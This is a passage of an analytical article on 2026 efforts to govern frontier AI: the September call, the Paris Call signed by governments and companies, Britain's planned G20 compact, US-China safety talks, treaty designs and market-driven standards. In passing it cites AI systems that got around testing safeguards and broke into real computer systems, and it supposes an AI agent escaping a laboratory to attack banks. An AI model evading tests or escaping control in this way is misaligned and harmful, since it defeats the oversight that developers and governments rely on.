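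Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds undefined. The United States, China, the United Kingdom and France are not among its signatories. Of the Network's ten members, only Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore are listed as signatories.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. He added that governments still had to find practical ways to involve more countries.

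### Companies sign in Paris

On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 government leaders, company heads, researchers and others, some by video. The meeting produced a second declaration, the Paris Call for the Security of Artificial Intelligence. The governments that signed it were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX.

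The leaders of the United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone took part, along with the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, but dpa-AFX does not name their countries among the signatories. The list of participants includes no EU officials. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said afterwards that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

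Five of the six governments had already signed the September call, so the Paris text added only France. The larger change was that seven companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the promises in detail. Developers of advanced models promise to publish known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate their systems and have a way to shut them down. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. The signatories intend to draw on the Network's work to build a common framework for assessing risks. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in one public repository.

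The repository could make broken promises easier to notice. If a company releases a model and no evaluation appears, outsiders can ask why. But the signatories decide what counts as sensitive, and Libnanews reports that the French presidency's announcement includes no timetable or penalties.

Companies can sign commitments even when their governments are reluctant to. OpenAI, for example, does not need a treaty to promise that outsiders may test its models. But a company's home government can still prevent such testing. On 11 October the Trump administration lifted a block that had stopped American laboratories from giving UK AISI early access to their models for safety tests, according to bdnews24.com's *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The administration could presumably impose the block again.

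The same article reports that about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want to go further than the Paris text. They propose an international body that would set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents, and they argue that voluntary company commitments are not enough. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures.

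### Britain's plan for the G20

The United Kingdom takes over the presidency of the G20 from the United States in December 2026. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
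- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

UK AISI is to publish proposed standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami in December. Burnham hopes to conclude the compact at the leaders' summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Governments would then have almost a year to study the first technical draft, while delegates in Geneva had only a day or two to study the plastics texts.

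Britain would have two drafting roles, as G20 president and through its AI Security Institute, but it has been careful about how much it asks for. In October the institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wants to work with industry to develop best practice that could later inform formal standards.

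Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in Delhi that the UK would work with India and others on technical standards, and pointed to India's experience of leading the G20 (interview in Asianet Newsable, *UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards*).

The G20 works by consensus and has no permanent secretariat. The United States and China are both members, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, quotes an unnamed senior figure who favours something close to a "coalition of the willing". Few people know what form the compact will take, and Politico expects Britain to begin with private talks and avoid any major move in Miami.

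Politico compares the plan with Gordon Brown's use of the G20 after the 2008 financial crisis. The largest economies were all losing money then, so each had a reason to prefer a joint response to the status quo. The governments do not agree that common rules on AI would be better than the status quo. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that President Trump told a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI.

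### Washington and Beijing

The United States has, however, been willing to discuss AI with China. The two countries held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their regular trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for AI safety. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

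Bessent described the purpose in November, saying that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident and that the two expect to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from Russian state media). Public statements did not include who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

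Neither the American nor the Chinese government has announced a joint drafting body or an outside monitor. Warnings may need little help from either. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese banks, both governments would benefit from China knowing that the attack was an accident. But China would have to believe the warning. A government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, so the warning alone proves little, like the assurances of Kydd's mediator. Evidence that China could check, such as the agent's logs, would help, but sharing it might reveal how the model works.

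The first dialogue took place within the trade consultations, so the two sides could link AI to other subjects and find a package that suits both. Linking subjects can also do harm. On 16 November the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which China opposed. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that three days later Xi told Trump the two countries should coordinate against AI risks and keep AI under human control.

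The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. The truce in their trade dispute runs out in January. If it collapses, the AI talks may also stop for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Who should be in the room

Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States, and most of their closest rivals are in China. Either government can block a text in a body that works by consensus, and can ignore a text that other governments adopt without it. Proposals for an AI agreement differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

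In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety* (2024), Kristina Fort compares three groups that could write standards. The first is the governments that signed the Seoul Declaration on AI in May 2024, the second adds China, and the third is open to every country. Fort argues that all three could work in parallel, with the safety institutes keeping their standards consistent.

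A small group of willing governments can agree on more because it leaves out those that would object. This works if the members can carry out the policy themselves, but works badly if the policy is about companies from a country whose government is absent. Fort's small group included the United States, which signed in Seoul. The group that signed the September call does not include it, so the group can test models already on sale in its members' countries but depends on companies' goodwill to test them any earlier.

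A group with both the United States and China would include the governments with the most direct control over developers. The commitments it drafted would probably be modest, since the less willing of the two would set the limit and each would want proof that the other was complying. So far they have agreed to warn each other and talk about testing, which doesn't require either to slow down or restrict a model. Other countries would have little say, although an accident could harm them too.

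Near-universal membership solves that problem but gives up much of the control. The UN General Assembly can outvote the United States, as it did over the panel, but it cannot regulate American companies. Similarly, G20 leaders adopted a declaration in Johannesburg in November 2025 despite opposition from the United States, which had boycotted the summit. Britain could try to adopt its compact over American opposition too, but it would still need American cooperation to apply it to OpenAI or Anthropic.

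### Starting small, or starting later

Governments could also begin with a *framework convention*, a treaty that sets out general aims and leaves firm duties to later protocols. They did this for ozone, with the Vienna Convention of 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later. A host state can sign a convention while giving up little, and a drafter can then present new evidence at regular meetings.

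The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, a leading host of AI developers, helped negotiate it as an observer and signed it. American negotiators wanted the convention to concentrate on public authorities, and under the compromise each government largely decides for itself how to deal with risks from private companies. The United States therefore remains largely free to decide what its developers must do.

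The same governments would have to agree to any later protocols. The ozone talks moved quickly from general aims to cuts, partly because the United States wanted cuts. On AI, the leading host state opposes global rules, so a convention might go years without serious protocols. Members could reduce this risk by agreeing at the start that technical limits can be tightened by majority vote, as the ozone treaty allows. But a host state that expects to lose such votes would have less reason to join.

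A third approach is to agree now on duties that take effect only when AI reaches a dangerous level. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that starts strict oversight once the computing power used to develop a model passes a threshold. A network of safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The threshold in the September call is much weaker, since crossing it would only bring governments together to talk.

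Such a treaty is easier to accept if governments don't know whose companies will reach the threshold first. Suppose a pause would spare each of two states harm worth 6, but the state in the lead would lose 10 by pausing. The leader would end up 4 worse off and the other state 6 better off. A state that puts its chance of being in the lead at *p* expects to gain 6 − 10*p*, so it signs if *p* is below 0.6. Two evenly matched rivals would both sign. A state that puts its chance at 0.8 would expect to lose 2 and refuse.

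Even a state that signed willingly would have a reason to back out when its own company reached the threshold, because ignoring the treaty would then leave it better off by 4. The governments would also have to agree that the threshold had been crossed. Computing power is easier to define than danger, but a developer can make a model more capable without using more computing power. A threshold based on test results would track danger more closely, but the Network's pilot showed how far institutes' scores for the same model can differ.

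Each of these designs needs the host states' consent at some point. The small group can begin without it, while the framework convention and the threshold treaty postpone the point at which consent means giving something up. Postponing helps only if something changes in the meantime, such as new evidence of harm emerging or a different country taking the lead. It could also make things worse if one country's lead grows and its government becomes more confident that it would be the one to make the sacrifice.

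### Selling into a market with rules

Standards can spread without a new agreement. A company that wants to sell in a large market has to follow that market's rules, and may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect, because the EU's rules have often spread this way.

Suppose an American developer earns 60 at home and 25 in the EU. Meeting an EU standard in all its products would cost 10, while making a separate version for the EU would cost 4. The developer makes the separate version, and its products elsewhere stay the same. If the standard concerns how the developer trains the model, a separate version may be impossible. The developer then spends 10 to keep sales of 25, and customers everywhere get the safer model. But if the standard would delay every release and cost the developer 30, it would do better to leave the EU.

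The EU's AI Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. In 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code that companies can use to show compliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused but remained subject to the Act. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in October 2026 that the Act was enough to deal with risks from rogue AI, according to the bdnews24.com article on the scientists' letter.

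International standards can gain force in a similar way. Under a WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments are expected to base product regulations on relevant international standards where suitable ones exist. A voluntary standard from ISO and IEC can therefore end up in many countries' laws. Public purchasing works faster because a ministry can refuse to buy from a company that lacks a certificate without needing a new law. Companies that want these contracts may adopt the standards even if their own government has signed neither declaration.

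However, market access gives a government power only over models that companies want to sell in its territory, and some of the danger arises before a model goes on sale. The leaders behind the September call mention AI systems that got around testing safeguards and broke into real computer systems, and UK AISI warns that risks now emerge during development. If a developer keeps its most capable model for internal use, the EU cannot gain leverage by threatening to bar that model from its market. It could threaten to restrict the developer's other products, but that would hurt European users more.

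Standards that spread this way may also require little of companies. The companies with the most advanced models have the most expertise and can send the most people to drafting meetings, but they have little reason to propose rules that would force them to change. UK AISI develops its best practice with these companies because it needs their knowledge and cooperation, so the result may be a careful description of what the better companies already do.

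Host governments push in the same direction. The American government's safety accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, for example, is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism. If the G20 needs American consent, that accord is a likely starting point for the Manchester Compact, and Washington would need a reason to accept anything stricter. Governments can also use purchasing to spread their preferences. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's definition of political neutrality. The order gave companies a reason to change their products but had little to do with preventing accidents.

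A standard based on existing practice can bring slower companies up to the level of the best and make it harder for the best to drop their safeguards when competition increases. But if most leading companies already meet the standard, high compliance will be weak evidence of its effect, as with the European sulphur treaty of 1985. To measure that effect, researchers would need a record of what each company did before the standard existed. The first public reports under the Hiroshima code provide part of that record, though they are incomplete and unaudited.
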